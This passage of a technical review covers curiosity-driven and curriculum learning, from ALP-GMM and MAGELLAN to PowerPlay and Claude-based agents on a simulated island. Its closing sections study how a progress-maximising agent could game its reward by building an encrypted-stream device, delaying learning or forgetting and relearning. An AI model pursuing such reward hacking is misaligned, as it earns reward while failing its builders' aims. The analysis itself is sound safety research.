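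The walker's body also changes which courses are worth proposing. Most of the courses were impossible for a walker with short legs. Trained with ALP-GMM, it mastered only 14.9 percent of them, while a hand-made curriculum that started with the easiest courses reached more than 20 percent. The progress signal could not make up for the curriculum's built-in knowledge of where to begin. A four-legged walker mastered nearly all the courses even when they were chosen at random, so the progress signal had little to add.

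A task description can also include irrelevant dimensions. In one harder set of courses, two of the 12 numbers describing each course controlled only the colour of the obstacles. ALP-GMM still mastered 80 percent of the test courses, against 68 percent for the hand-made curriculum, which had been well ahead early in training. In an abstract test with a simulated learner, the researchers added between 10 and 50 useless dimensions. RIAC then did better than random choice only at the beginning, but ALP-GMM still performed well. So a method based on learning progress can work despite irrelevant dimensions, though this depends on how the program groups its experience.

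With ALP-GMM, the builder doesn't have to guess how difficult each course is or what order to put them in, but must still supply a generator that turns numbers into courses, limits for each number, and a score. Here the score rewarded moving forward and penalised effort and head movement. No setting of the two numbers that define a course produces a staircase, so the algorithm can't propose one, and a walker that learned to jump on the spot would get no credit for it. The builder's choices also affect which courses count as similar, through the units if the program measures distance in the raw numbers, or through the limits if it rescales them to a common range.

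### A fixed list of 107 items

A list is the clearest case of a task space chosen by people. In the Minecraft study described earlier, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, the researchers asked an agent to obtain one of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, within five minutes. Many items require obtaining others first. The researchers counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5 percent of attempts.

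A curriculum is useful here because most of the tasks are too hard for the agent to learn at any given moment. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the agent can currently learn only one of them. If it chooses tasks at random, it needs about 100 times as much practice to get the same experience of that task as it would by practicing only that one.

Some earlier methods select tasks of medium difficulty, where the agent succeeds some of the time. The study explains why this can fail. If an agent has to collect jungle wood but starts in a jungle only 20 percent of the time, it can never succeed more than 20 percent of the time, however skilled it becomes. The task would always look moderately difficult, but learning progress on it falls to zero once the agent has mastered it.

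The number of items learned depended on the training method:

- With tasks chosen at random, the agent learned 17 items.
- When it also received a small bonus for collecting any item on the list, it learned 43. The bonus halved each time it collected the same item again.
- When the bonus covered only items that it did not yet obtain reliably, it learned about 70.
- With the last bonus and a curriculum based on absolute learning progress, it learned 82.
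- With the same bonus and a curriculum that counted only improvements, it learned 79 at its best.

The last of these methods was unstable. For example, when the agent got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum assigned that task more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface, improved at collecting other surface items, and forgot how to mine. Only 24 of the 107 items were on the surface, so the total dropped sharply until the curriculum detected progress underground again, after about 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. These cycles disappeared with absolute progress.

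The researchers ran each method only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They report that runs varied little, and describe the study as "partial work". They did not report a run with the progress curriculum but no bonus. The bonus accounted for most of the gain over random choice, from 17 to about 70, and the curriculum added about 12 more. The bonus rewarded the items people had put on the list, so much of the agent's apparent curiosity came from direct rewards for things the researchers had named.

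The list also contained six items that the researchers later found to be impossible to obtain. Choosing tasks at random would waste about 5 percent of attempts on them, while a progress-based curriculum should mostly avoid them because their success rate stays at zero. A curriculum can thus compensate for impossible tasks on the list, but not for tasks missing from it. An agent that had learned to obtain the other 107 items would make no further progress on the list, even though Minecraft offers far more to do that the list left out, such as building a shelter.

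### Goal spaces learned from observation

The robot could learn its task space instead of being given one. In the framework of Forestier and colleagues, the features that describe an outcome may be given or learned. They mention generative models, which are networks that learn to produce data like the data they have seen, and cite 2018 work by Péré and colleagues and by Laversanne-Finot and colleagues. Such a network can compress a camera image into a short list of numbers. A goal is then a point in this compressed space, and the robot tries to bring about a scene that the network would compress to the same numbers. Nobody has to tell the robot that there is a ball or write a program to track it. Portelas and colleagues suggest running a copy of ALP-GMM in each goal space that an agent discovers.

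If a network learns the task space by compressing images, the builder doesn't have to list the objects, but what the network represents depends on the training images and the measure of error. If the ball lies in the same place in every training image, the network won't learn to represent its position, and the robot won't set itself the goal of moving it. If every pixel counts equally toward the error, the network may neglect a small ball, as a learner that predicts raw pixels can. And if the compressed numbers mix several objects, a goal may require the robot to move two toys at once, as in the single goal space that worked badly for Forestier and colleagues.

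A learned task space, unlike a hand-made one, can contain things the builder never thought of. The builder still influences it by choosing where the camera points, what it records before training begins, and how the network's errors are measured. These choices shape the space less directly than a list of objects does, and it is harder to foresee what they will exclude.

### A language model that predicts its own progress

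Progress is hard to measure when the set of goals is very large. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent built on a language model whose goals are instructions in ordinary language. With 10,000 goals and ten attempts per test, measuring progress on every goal once takes 100,000 attempts. If the agent only records results for the goals it happens to practise, it won't notice when practising one goal has made another easier. Experts can sort the goals into groups and measure progress for each group, but this assumes that practice in one group never helps in another, and it hides differences within a group.

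MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to predict whether the agent will succeed. The model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it outputs a probability of success, C(g). It learns from the results of the agent's recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor and calculates

progress on goal g = | C now(g) − C earlier(g) |

The agent chooses goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100 to 20 percent.

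Suppose the agent has been practising one goal and its predicted success has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, so its progress is 0.3. It has never tried a second goal with a similar description. Because the language model represents the two in a similar way, training on the first also changes its prediction for the second, perhaps from 0.15 to 0.35. The agent therefore sees progress of 0.2 on a goal it has never attempted, where a separate record for each goal would contain nothing. (These figures are invented.)

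Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only world they designed, where the goals belong to hidden families based on common sense. They report that the agent mastered all the goals with MAGELLAN, while earlier methods failed unless experts supplied the groups. MAGELLAN did about as well as a method with expert groups, and it could estimate progress on goals that were new to the agent. When they kept the language model fixed and trained only the small network on top, the results were poor, so the predictor had to learn from the agent's own experience which goals belong together. But common-sense families favour a language model, which has learned common sense from human text, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work where goals with similar descriptions differ greatly in difficulty.

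MAGELLAN removes the need for expert groups and constant testing, but the researchers still provide the set of starting situations and instructions, and a function that decides whether the agent has achieved a goal. The aim of training is to raise the average success rate over this set, with every goal counting equally. The goal space grows during training only when the researchers add goals. The space of language instructions may be vast, but the agent can only practise those for which someone has defined success.

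Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, classify even intrinsic motivation as a need that the designer has built in. They observe that most developmental robots receive their high-level purposes either hard-coded or in some structured form. They are concerned that a robot that generates its own goals may learn things that are of no use to the people around it, not that designers have too much influence. They therefore use language models to turn a person's request into additional drives. Each drive is a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to calculate how far the robot is from the desired state. If the robot's abilities and sensors can't support the request, the system replies that this robot can't achieve the purpose.

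## Self-invented tasks and the judge of what is worth learning

The agents in the Minecraft and MAGELLAN experiments could only practise goals that people had supplied. An agent that invents its own tasks would face far more possible tasks than it could ever practise, and most of them would be impossible or pointless, so it needs a way to decide which to keep.

### Searching for a task and its solution together

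Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, starts from the set of all tasks that a computer can describe. His method, PowerPlay, trains a problem solver, which can be an ordinary program or a neural network. It searches for pairs that consist of a new task and a change to the solver, and accepts a pair if it can show that:

- the present solver can't solve the new task
- the changed solver can solve it
- the changed solver can still solve every task accepted earlier

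The changed solver then replaces the old one, the task joins the list, and the search starts again.

Each task has an identifier that the solver reads as input and a procedure that decides whether the solver has succeeded. A task might be to answer one pattern with another, or to move a robot's arm to some point within 200 steps without bumping into anything. Since a task can include a limit on time or memory, solving an old task faster counts as a new task. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum improvement so that the solver doesn't keep making tiny gains forever.

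Searching for a task and its solution together can be much quicker than searching for the solution to a given task, even though there are many more possibilities, because there is often some easy task that the solver can't do yet.

The search runs through candidate programs. Each candidate has to invent a task, change a copy of the solver and demonstrate that the three conditions hold, and shorter candidates get more time:

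time for a candidate = current limit × 2^−(length of the candidate in bits)

If no candidate succeeds, the limit doubles. For example, a 4-bit candidate that needs 100 steps succeeds once the limit reaches 2,048, which gives it 128 steps. A 10-bit candidate that needs 50 steps would not succeed until the limit reached 65,536. PowerPlay therefore accepts the 4-bit candidate, although it takes twice as long to run.

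As the list of tasks grows, checking that the solver can still do the old ones could take up most of the time. PowerPlay can reduce this work by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If it changes a part that only three old tasks depend on, it retests only those three. In a world that changes unpredictably, it can't repeat an old task under the same conditions, so it replays the recorded inputs and checks that the solver still responds with the same actions. The same task with different noise counts as a new task, because the system can't in general distinguish noise from the rest of the input.

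Each accepted task is a small piece of competence progress, since the solver goes from failing to succeeding. But PowerPlay takes the first pair it can find and verify, and doesn't look for the one that would bring the most progress. Schmidhuber calls this greedy and concedes that discovering many easy tasks may keep the system from learning hard ones, at least for a while. He defends this by arguing that the theoretically optimal curious agent, which would look further ahead, is not practical to build.

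### A network that invents eye movements

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tested the method on two neural networks. The first network divided the points of a square into two classes. To invent a task, PowerPlay picked a point and required the network to reverse its answer there without changing its answers for the points it had already learned. PowerPlay could also set the task of simplifying the network by shrinking its weights. At first, a straight line could separate the classes. After a few tasks the boundary had to bend, and it became more crooked as tasks were added.

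The second network moved a window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. The window was 81 pixels wide and sharper in the middle, like the human eye, and the network could shift it in four directions by 1 to 81 pixels. Each task started with a few input numbers for which the network failed to stop within a time limit. PowerPlay then changed some of the network's weights at random until it did stop, and stored the state of a few of its neurons at that moment. From then on, those neurons had to end in the same state whenever the network received those numbers.

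In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks, of which 67 were new sequences of movements. The other 273 made the network simpler or reduced the number of connections it used. PowerPlay could change 1 to 15 weights at a time, but new skills required changes to only 2.9 of the 1,120 weights on average. A small change usually affects few old tasks, which makes it quick to verify, so PowerPlay tends to find it first. As a result, the network reused most of its weights for each new skill. Srivastava and colleagues report one run in detail and write that others gave consistent results.

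The experiment is good evidence that the loop works and that the network doesn't forget, but much weaker evidence that the tasks were worth learning. The network never had to find anything in the photograph. Any movement that came to an end would do, and the network's final state became the right answer. Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, and left it to future work to test whether a system that has played for a while learns a user's tasks faster. Schmidhuber notes that one can generally design outside tasks for which the self-invented ones are useless or even slow the search down.

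### Language, search order and cost

PowerPlay invents its own tasks, but the user defines the sets of possible tasks, solvers and candidate programs, as well as the search algorithm. Schmidhuber writes that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on all of these. In practice, he suggests restricting the sets heavily, for example to valid programs in one programming language or to a few kinds of goal for a robot arm.

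The programming language affects which task comes first. In the example above, PowerPlay chose the 4-bit candidate over the 10-bit one. In a language with a short instruction for what the 10-bit candidate does, that candidate might take only 3 bits. It would then succeed when the limit reached 512, and PowerPlay would accept its task first. Since the next search would start from a different solver, the two languages could lead to very different skills.

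Srivastava and colleagues gave the simplification task the shortest possible code, a single bit, so the search spent about half its time trying to simplify the network. With a four-bit code, it would have spent an eighth as much time on this in each round. The short code probably contributed to the large share of simplifications among the 340 tasks.

A later version of PowerPlay replaces the three conditions with a cost, and accepts any change that lowers the total cost by a minimum amount. One of Schmidhuber's examples is:

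cost = length of the solver + α × sum over all tasks of (time needed − reward)

An unsolved task counts as taking the maximum time. Suppose the maximum is 100 steps, the reward for solving a new task is 150, and an unsolved task earns nothing. If the solver learns to do a new task in 40 steps, that task's share of the sum falls from 100 to −110, a drop of 210. With α set to 1, PowerPlay would accept the new skill even if it made the solver almost 210 bits longer. With α at 0.1, it would accept only about 21 extra bits. A user who chooses a larger α therefore lets the system collect more skills and bulkier ones. This version can also forget an old skill if the total cost still falls.

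Schmidhuber suggests that people could regularly insert tasks of their own to push the system in a "human-understandable or otherwise useful direction".

### Language models that write their own exercises

Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built a system in which two modules bet against each other. One could propose an experiment in the form of a program and predict its result, and the other could accept the bet by predicting a different result. The computer then ran the program and transferred reward from the module that was wrong to the one that was right. Both modules could therefore gain reward by finding results that the other could not yet predict.

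Language models have made a related idea practical on a larger scale. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both proposes tasks and learns to solve them. The tasks are about short computer programs, and there are three types:

- In deduction, the solver sees a program and its input and has to work out the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it.
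- In induction, it sees examples of inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

The model first fills a store of examples for each type of task. To make a new deduction or abduction task, it reads several stored examples and writes a program with an input. The computer checks that the program is valid, is safe and always gives the same result, and runs it to get the output. For an induction task, the model takes a stored program and writes a set of new inputs and a description, and the computer calculates the outputs. People therefore don't have to write the questions or mark the answers.

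The computer can check any number of these tasks, but no other kind. A model in this loop can't set itself the task of writing a good story, since no program can decide whether it has succeeded. The designers chose the three types of task and the form of the check, and the model's original training, much of it on human writing, had already shaped which programs it would write.

### Difficulty and progress

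The proposer also needs a reason to write useful exercises. A common aim is to reward it for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. A simple rule lets the solver make several attempts and then gives the proposer:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if none succeed

The proposer thus gets no reward for a task that the solver always solves or never solves. The table shows this rule applied to four invented tasks, with eight attempts before and after practice.

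| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Proposer's reward before practice | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Guessing one of four outputs | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule treats the second and third tasks alike because it measures only difficulty. The third could be a noisy TV written as a program, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether it prints 0, 1, 2 or 3. It would pass the checks because the same input always gives the same output. The proposer could then keep earning rewards by supplying new inputs, although the solver would learn nothing.

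The rule even favours such guesses. If the solver succeeds with probability p on each of eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p. This is highest when p is about 0.26, so a task where the solver guesses among four outputs gives the proposer almost the maximum, 0.65, while one where it guesses between two gives only 0.50. A rule whose reward peaked at a success rate of one half would instead favour guessing between two outputs.

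*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves a similar result for agents that seek surprise, whose expected reward is the information gain plus a term for noise that never fades. This matters less in practice if most tasks between the trivial and the impossible can be learned, because difficulty is then a reasonable stand-in for progress. Difficulty is a poor stand-in if the proposer can easily find puzzles that only luck can solve.

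Rewarding the proposer for the solver's improvement would be safer, but that improvement is harder to measure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber name three obstacles to learning which tasks bring progress. The tasks that bring progress change as the solver learns. Finding out how much a single task helped may require a whole phase of training. When the solver trains on many tasks together, it is very hard to tell which of them caused the improvement.

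Curricula that track progress, such as MAGELLAN and the Minecraft curriculum, avoid some of this by following success rates over time or predicting them from similar goals. But a newly invented task has no past success rates to follow. PowerPlay can measure progress on such a task because it tests the solver before and after changing it. Doing this for a large language model would require a separate round of training for every proposed exercise.

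An agent that trains on its own output also risks model collapse. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that a language model deteriorates if it simply keeps training on text it has generated, and that researchers have had to modify or filter the generated data. Running the programs can rule out wrong answers, but it can't ensure that the exercises stay varied.

Other systems filter their self-made tasks by interestingness, by rewards for the agent's whole course of action, or by running code. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) cites *OS-Genesis* (2025), which generates training examples for agents that operate graphical user interfaces, as one of these systems. The 2026 paper also describes *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), in which a language model has to propose its own tasks and keeps its memory in files. Its researchers studied the results only qualitatively.

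### Learnable tasks that never run out

A progress measure can exclude tasks that are impossible or already mastered, but it may not exclude pointless tasks that can be learned, and there could be infinitely many of these.

Schmidhuber notes that PowerPlay could avoid all retesting by reserving an unused part of the solver for each trivial new task. But he argues that the system will eventually run out of storage and have to find solutions that serve several tasks at once. He expects many systems to start doing this much earlier, because a solution that reuses existing parts is often easier to find. A trivial task like copying an input to the output may be acceptable at first, but it stops being new once the solver can copy anything. He says experiments are needed to see how strong these effects are.

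His argument depends on how well the learner generalises. In a long corridor of lamps, each with its own pattern that repeats every eight presses, a learner that starts from scratch at each lamp can keep making progress as long as there are new lamps. A learner that has understood that all the lamps repeat every eight presses needs only eight bits to record a new lamp's pattern, after which it can predict everything the lamp does. It has nothing left to compress, so its compression progress stops.

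Generalisation solves only part of the problem. A robot that can put a cup on a table could still learn to balance it on its rim, on its handle, or on top of a stick. Each trick might require new skills and bring real progress, but few people would want a robot to spend years on them. Unlike the lamps, these tasks are trivial only by human standards, which a measure of progress does not include.

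*OMNI* (2023) therefore adds a judge. It starts from the idea that people have an intuition for which problems are worthwhile but find it hard to define, let alone measure. Language models may have absorbed some of this intuition from training on large amounts of human writing. The method looks for tasks that the agent can learn and that a language model judges interesting.

If an agent chooses among 10 worthwhile tasks and 990 pointless variations, all with equal expected progress, and is guided by progress alone, it spends 1 percent of its practice on the worthwhile tasks. If a judge keeps all 10 and rejects 95 percent of the variations, the share rises to about 17 percent. But if the judge wrongly rejects one of the 10, the agent may never practise it, even if it could have learned a lot from it. The benefit of a judge depends on how common pointless tasks are and which mistakes the judge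 makes.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to tasks that a language model invents and writes as code, along with their environments. Such a model could propose the staircase that ALP-GMM could not, if the simulator supports it.

The language model judges twice whether a task is interesting. First, it sees a small group of related tasks from an archive and tries to write an interesting new one. Then it compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is, for example, novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The second check is there because the whole archive is too long for the model to read at once, and because evaluating an idea is often easier for a model than coming up with a good one. The paper compares this with researchers who develop an idea from a few earlier works and then check the literature to see whether it is new.

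The second check also makes the judge's decision depend on what the agent has already done, so the judge might accept a first staircase but reject a tenth. But the builders still choose the language model, the wording of its instructions, how similarity is measured and how many archived tasks are used for comparison. The instructions include the word "worthwhile", and deciding what is worthwhile requires a value judgement that can't come from the agent's own learning.

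### Human interest and machine progress

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language models have worked in practice as judges of which tasks are interesting, but doubt that the approach will generalise, because they think it amounts to asking what a human would like to learn next. Humans and machines differ in how they learn and what they already know, so a task that would teach a person a lot may teach a machine little. They add that today's language models have no special insight into what they themselves could learn next. In unexplored fields, it is unclear whether such a judge could tell a promising direction from an unpromising one.

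The networks trained on cellular automata show how a judge's recommendations could differ from learning progress. A human-trained judge that has read about rule 30 might recommend it, although the networks made no progress on it. The same judge might dismiss rule 54 as yet another pattern of black and white cells, although the networks were still improving on it. Wrongly dismissing a task is the more serious mistake if the agent also has a progress signal. The agent will soon abandon rule 30, but the signal can't correct the dismissal of rule 54, because an agent that never practises on it has no progress to measure.

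The judge brings human aims back in, which may suit a builder who wants a robot to learn useful things rather than balance cups on sticks. This is more worrying for a builder who wants discoveries that people would not have thought of. Occasionally letting the agent practise a task that the judge has rejected would reveal some of the judge's mistakes, just as random actions let a robot return to a region it has wrongly abandoned.

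Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, would define interest in terms of the agent itself, but without measuring its compression. They start from a small set of basic operations, such as retrieving or comparing, and rules for combining them. They call everything that can be built from these the closure. For example, the number 1 and addition produce all positive whole numbers, and subtraction adds zero and the negative ones. A discovery is interesting if it expands the closure through a new operation or a new way of combining old ones.

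By this standard, another lamp with an eight-press pattern is uninteresting to an agent that can already detect and repeat patterns, even if it has yet to learn this particular one. Momennejad and Raileanu use the idea to criticise Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft using a language model. Voyager proposes its own goals and saves the code that achieves them, but they object that nothing keeps its set of skills minimal and that the language model's weights determine how Voyager combines skills. Their own proposal has no human judge, but somebody must still decide what counts as a basic operation and which combinations are allowed.

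### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues studied what a capable agent does when it has neither a progress signal nor a list of goals. They connected Claude Code, a programming assistant running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on a small island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent perceived the world as text and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Each of 13 agents spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the researchers restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation but kept its notes.

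The agents received no task or score, but they did have some direction. The first message was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic reply asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted. A file also described it as a "naturally curious", easily bored agent that loved to explore and learn. Other instructions told it to record useful techniques.

The agents climbed, built towers, laid out pictures with the cubes, and used the ring as a basketball hoop and the rock as a bowling ball. Some also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a cube flew much higher when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the cube inherited the agent's speed. It predicted that throwing a cube while falling would shorten the flight, tried it, and was right. The researchers had not known about this effect, which a language model had added without being asked when it wrote the island's code.

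Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving each of them four one-hour tasks and comparing their performance with that of 13 new agents that had no notes. The table gives the main results.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the highest platform | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
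| Throw a block onto that platform without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar | similar |

The agents' knowledge was in their notes, because the language model itself did not change. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique, throwing the rock hard to produce extra blocks, the agent built an average of two towers instead of six. Its results on the other three tasks did not change.

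These results show that the agents learned something useful, but they don't isolate the effect of choosing their own activities. The new agents had spent no time on the island, so 30 hours of assigned exercises might have helped as much or more. The researchers also chose the tests, and three of the four involved building or throwing, which many of the agents had already practised.

The lessons agents recorded from experience sometimes hurt their performance. One agent had noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this false belief. Another had concluded that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never reached a raised platform in 30 hours, although other agents did so repeatedly. A robot may similarly avoid an activity after a few bad results,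 but a written warning can discourage even the occasional attempt that would correct the mistake.

The agent that never climbed also shows how an agent can keep busy with variations on one task. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it checked a list of the figures it had made, chose a new one, such as a butterfly, an anchor, an hourglass or a sailboat, and laid it out with the same cubes. Each figure was new, but the later ones probably taught the agent little. The agent's sense of what to do next came from a language model trained largely on human writing, but that didn't prevent a long series of similar tasks.

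The activities were also very human. An agent with no experience of people would have no reason to play basketball or lay out constellations. To test the influence of the personality file, the researchers ran five agents without it and with shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents were still prompted to continue and given instructions for taking notes, but the result suggests that most of the agents' interests came from the language model.

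In the same world, five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the personality file, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes. Only one of them recorded building a tower. How an agent behaves without a set task therefore depends heavily on how its developers trained the model, whether or not they meant to give it such interests.

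Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly interruptions partly because, after a few hours in one continuous session, an agent became less active and often fell into a loop of doing nothing.

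## What happens when an agent maximises progress

The agents on the island had no progress reward. An agent that has one and can plan well enough might earn it in ways its builder never considered.

### The encrypted stream

In October 2009 Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference about advanced AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), whose blog covered the talk live, he used compression progress to explain music, art, science and humour, much as in his 2008 paper. By his own later account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies how powerful AI systems could go wrong, told Schmidhuber in the discussion that an agent could make far more compression progress than through science by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of bits with a secret key and later reveals the key.

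Suppose the device encrypts a string of a million 1s with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like static. The agent watches the whole stream, and then the device displays the key. The table shows how many bits the agent needs to describe what it has seen. The lengths of the encryption program and the instruction to print 1s are invented.

| Part of the description | Before using the key | After using the key |
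|---|---|---|
| Encrypted stream, bit by bit | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Key | 256 | 256 |
| Encryption program | 0 | 8,000 |
| Instruction to print a million ones | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,256 | 8,306 |

The reward is the difference, 991,950 bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again. In the second round the agent already has the encryption program, so it receives 999,950 bits. From then on the device delivers 99.97 percent of the limit on total reward, which is the raw size of everything the agent observes. At the 100,000 bits per second that Schmidhuber assumes for a person, a round takes about ten seconds.

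This reward doesn't fade with practice. In the corridor of lamps, a learner that understood the general rule had nothing left to compress. Here the agent may understand the device perfectly after two rounds, but it still has to store each new stream bit by bit until it sees the key.

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past "can only help to better predict the future" in realistic worlds. This connection doesn't hold for the device, because each key explains a million past bits but predicts none of the next million.

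### What the example assumes

The example requires several things of the compressor:

- It can't break the cipher. At ten trillion keys per second, trying every key would take about 10⁶⁴ seconds. An ideal compressor would have the short description from the start, and the key would be worth almost nothing to it.
- It doesn't already have the key. An agent that chose the key itself and stored its whole history could use the key at once, so the device has to pick the key on its own.
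- It can use the key once it has it. A neural network that failed to learn rule 30 would probably treat both the stream and the key as noise.
- It is scored on old data. If the score covers only recent experience, the key has to appear before the stream drops out.

The controller must also be able to build or find such a device, and it must look ahead. The agent gets no reward while watching the stream, so a controller that maximises only the next step's reward would leave.

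Many existing agents fail one of these conditions. But a weaker device can be enough for a weaker learner, since the secret only has to be too hard for that learner to find and easy for it to use.

Schmidhuber's penalty for running time doesn't help much. If encryption takes ten steps per bit, the penalty adds about 23 bits to the new description, compared with 20 for printing the stream directly.

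### Rayhawk's seed and Looks's caveats

Moshe Looks's *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) describes a similar objection from Steve Rayhawk. An agent stores a long sequence from a pseudorandom generator, then reads the short seed and replaces the sequence with the seed and the generator. The compression progress can be arbitrarily large, but most people would find it very uninteresting.

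Looks asks how much this depends on how the agent measures its description. If the measure ignores running time, the agent can do without the seed by storing the beginning of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one matches. This description is about as short as the one that contains the seed, so the agent gains nothing by reading the seed.

If running time counts logarithmically, Looks estimates the gain as about the logarithm of the seed's length. This estimate applies to sequences so long that printing them takes about as many steps as there are seeds. For the million-bit stream the gain is larger. The searching program stores 256 bits of the stream, and its running time adds about 264 bits. The program with the key also stores 256 bits, but its running time adds only about 20. The gain is about 240 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million.

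But the agent would have to adopt a program that it could never finish running, or even check. Looks concedes that the principle is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't search all the seeds. He proposes giving different kinds of data different weights in advance, so that progress on pseudorandom sequences counts for nothing while progress on books or human faces counts. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical.

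His other caveat is about people's impatience. Standard theory uses exponential discounting, in which a reward r that is t steps in the future is worth r × γ^t now, where γ is between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals behave more as if it were worth r / (1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone viewing a painting can have an insight worth 10 bits now or one worth 15 bits two steps later. The hyperbolic values are 10 and 5, so the viewer takes the quick one. Five steps earlier, the values were about 1.7 and 1.9, so the viewer planned to wait. With exponential discounting, the ranking would never change.

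Schmidhuber's theory of art requires people to choose the sequence of glances that would bring the most progress. Looks concludes that they can't do this reliably and that they prefer experiences that control the pace for them. A film, for example, can hold back its ending, while a painting can't slow down a hasty viewer. Looks offers no experiment with artworks to support this claim about human taste.

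### Reasons to stay ignorant

The agent with the lamp earned more reward the later it found the rule, so an agent that maximises its total reward has a reason to put off learning.

Suppose an agent can drop apples from a tower and owns a book that contains the law of gravity. Describing a fall takes 100 bits without the law and 20 with it, and the law itself takes 500 bits. If the agent reads the book first, the law begins to save more bits than it takes at the seventh drop. The agent earns 60 bits then and nothing from later drops. If it drops 1,000 apples before opening the book, it earns 79,500 bits. An agent that values all rewards equally, whenever they come, would leave the book closed until just before the end of its life, and would predict falls badly until then.

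In Schmidhuber's design the compressor trains on its own schedule, so the controller can't stop the training. But the controller chooses what the agent observes, so it can keep the agent away from the book.

Discounting shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. If each drop multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.99, the agent gains by waiting for another apple until it has saved up 7,920 bits, so it would open the book after 106 drops.

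Information gain doesn't create this incentive. An agent that maximises it without discounting is indifferent to when it learns, as with the alarm that may never ring.

Learning progress measured as falling error is also neutral. Adding up the rewards from Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity's formula over a region's whole history, nearly everything cancels:

total reward from a region = 15 × (average error at the start − average error at the end)

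The averages here cover the first and last 15 values of E(t), and the result assumes that the region never splits. It doesn't matter when the agent learns, provided it has time left to collect the reward.

### Forgetting and relearning

The same sum shows that an agent with a signed error measure can't increase its total reward by forgetting, because it loses as much reward when its error rises as it gains when the error falls again.

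A measure that counts only improvements has no such protection. Suppose the agent learns the lamp's rule after 128 presses, loses it, and finds it again. Its description grows by 100 bits and then shrinks by 100. Only the shrinking counts, so the agent gains 100 bits of reward each time it repeats this, without pressing the button again.

Signed compression progress can also reward forgetting, but only if new data arrive before the agent relearns what it forgot. The agent loses 100 bits when it forgets the rule. If it presses the button 50 more times and then relearns the rule, it gains 150 bits, a net gain of 50.

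Absolute learning progress rewards an agent for getting worse at a skill as well as for getting better. With the formula at N = 3, an agent earns a total of 1.35 when its success rate on a skill climbs from 0 to 0.9 and levels off. If the rate later falls to 0.4, levels off and climbs back to 0.9, the agent earns another 1.5, more than it got for acquiring the skill.

Existing systems don't necessarily exploit this loophole. A program that picks tasks by recent progress doesn't plan to forget anything, and in the Minecraft study the absolute measure even ended the cycles of forgetting. The risk comes from a controller that plans for total reward. If it discovered that practising one task damages its skill at another, it could alternate between the two forever.

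To stop an agent from earning reward by forgetting and relearning, a builder can keep the best compressor found so far and reward the agent only for beating it on the same history. PowerPlay similarly rejects any change that loses an old skill. Schmidhuber's rule of storing everything also helps, because an agent that deletes old experience can meet the same regularity again as if it were new.

The table compares the measures for an agent that maximises its total reward without discounting. The comparison for the encrypted stream applies when each key comes after its stream.

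| Measure | Encrypted stream | Learning later | Forgetting and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress, signed | About a million bits per key | Rewarded | Rewarded if new data arrive in between |
| Compression progress, gains only | About a million bits per key | Rewarded | Rewarded without limit |
| Fall in error per region, signed | No reward, since old errors keep their scores | Neutral | No net reward |
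| Absolute learning progress | No reward, for the same reason | Neutral | Rewarded |
| Information gain | At most 256 bits per key | Neutral | Rewarded if the learner can lose what it believes |

Changing the measure, however, may only change which device yields the most reward. The reward in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* depends on how much an observation improves the agent's later predictions. Under this reward, a key that appears after the stream would yield nothing. But a device that reveals the key halfway through would let the agent predict the remaining half a million bits exactly, for a reward of about 500,000 bits.

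### Data made to be compressed

The device is an extreme case of a more general preference. An agent that seeks compression progress has no reason to prefer data about the world to data designed to be compressed, and artificial data can contain many more regularities that are hard to see at first.

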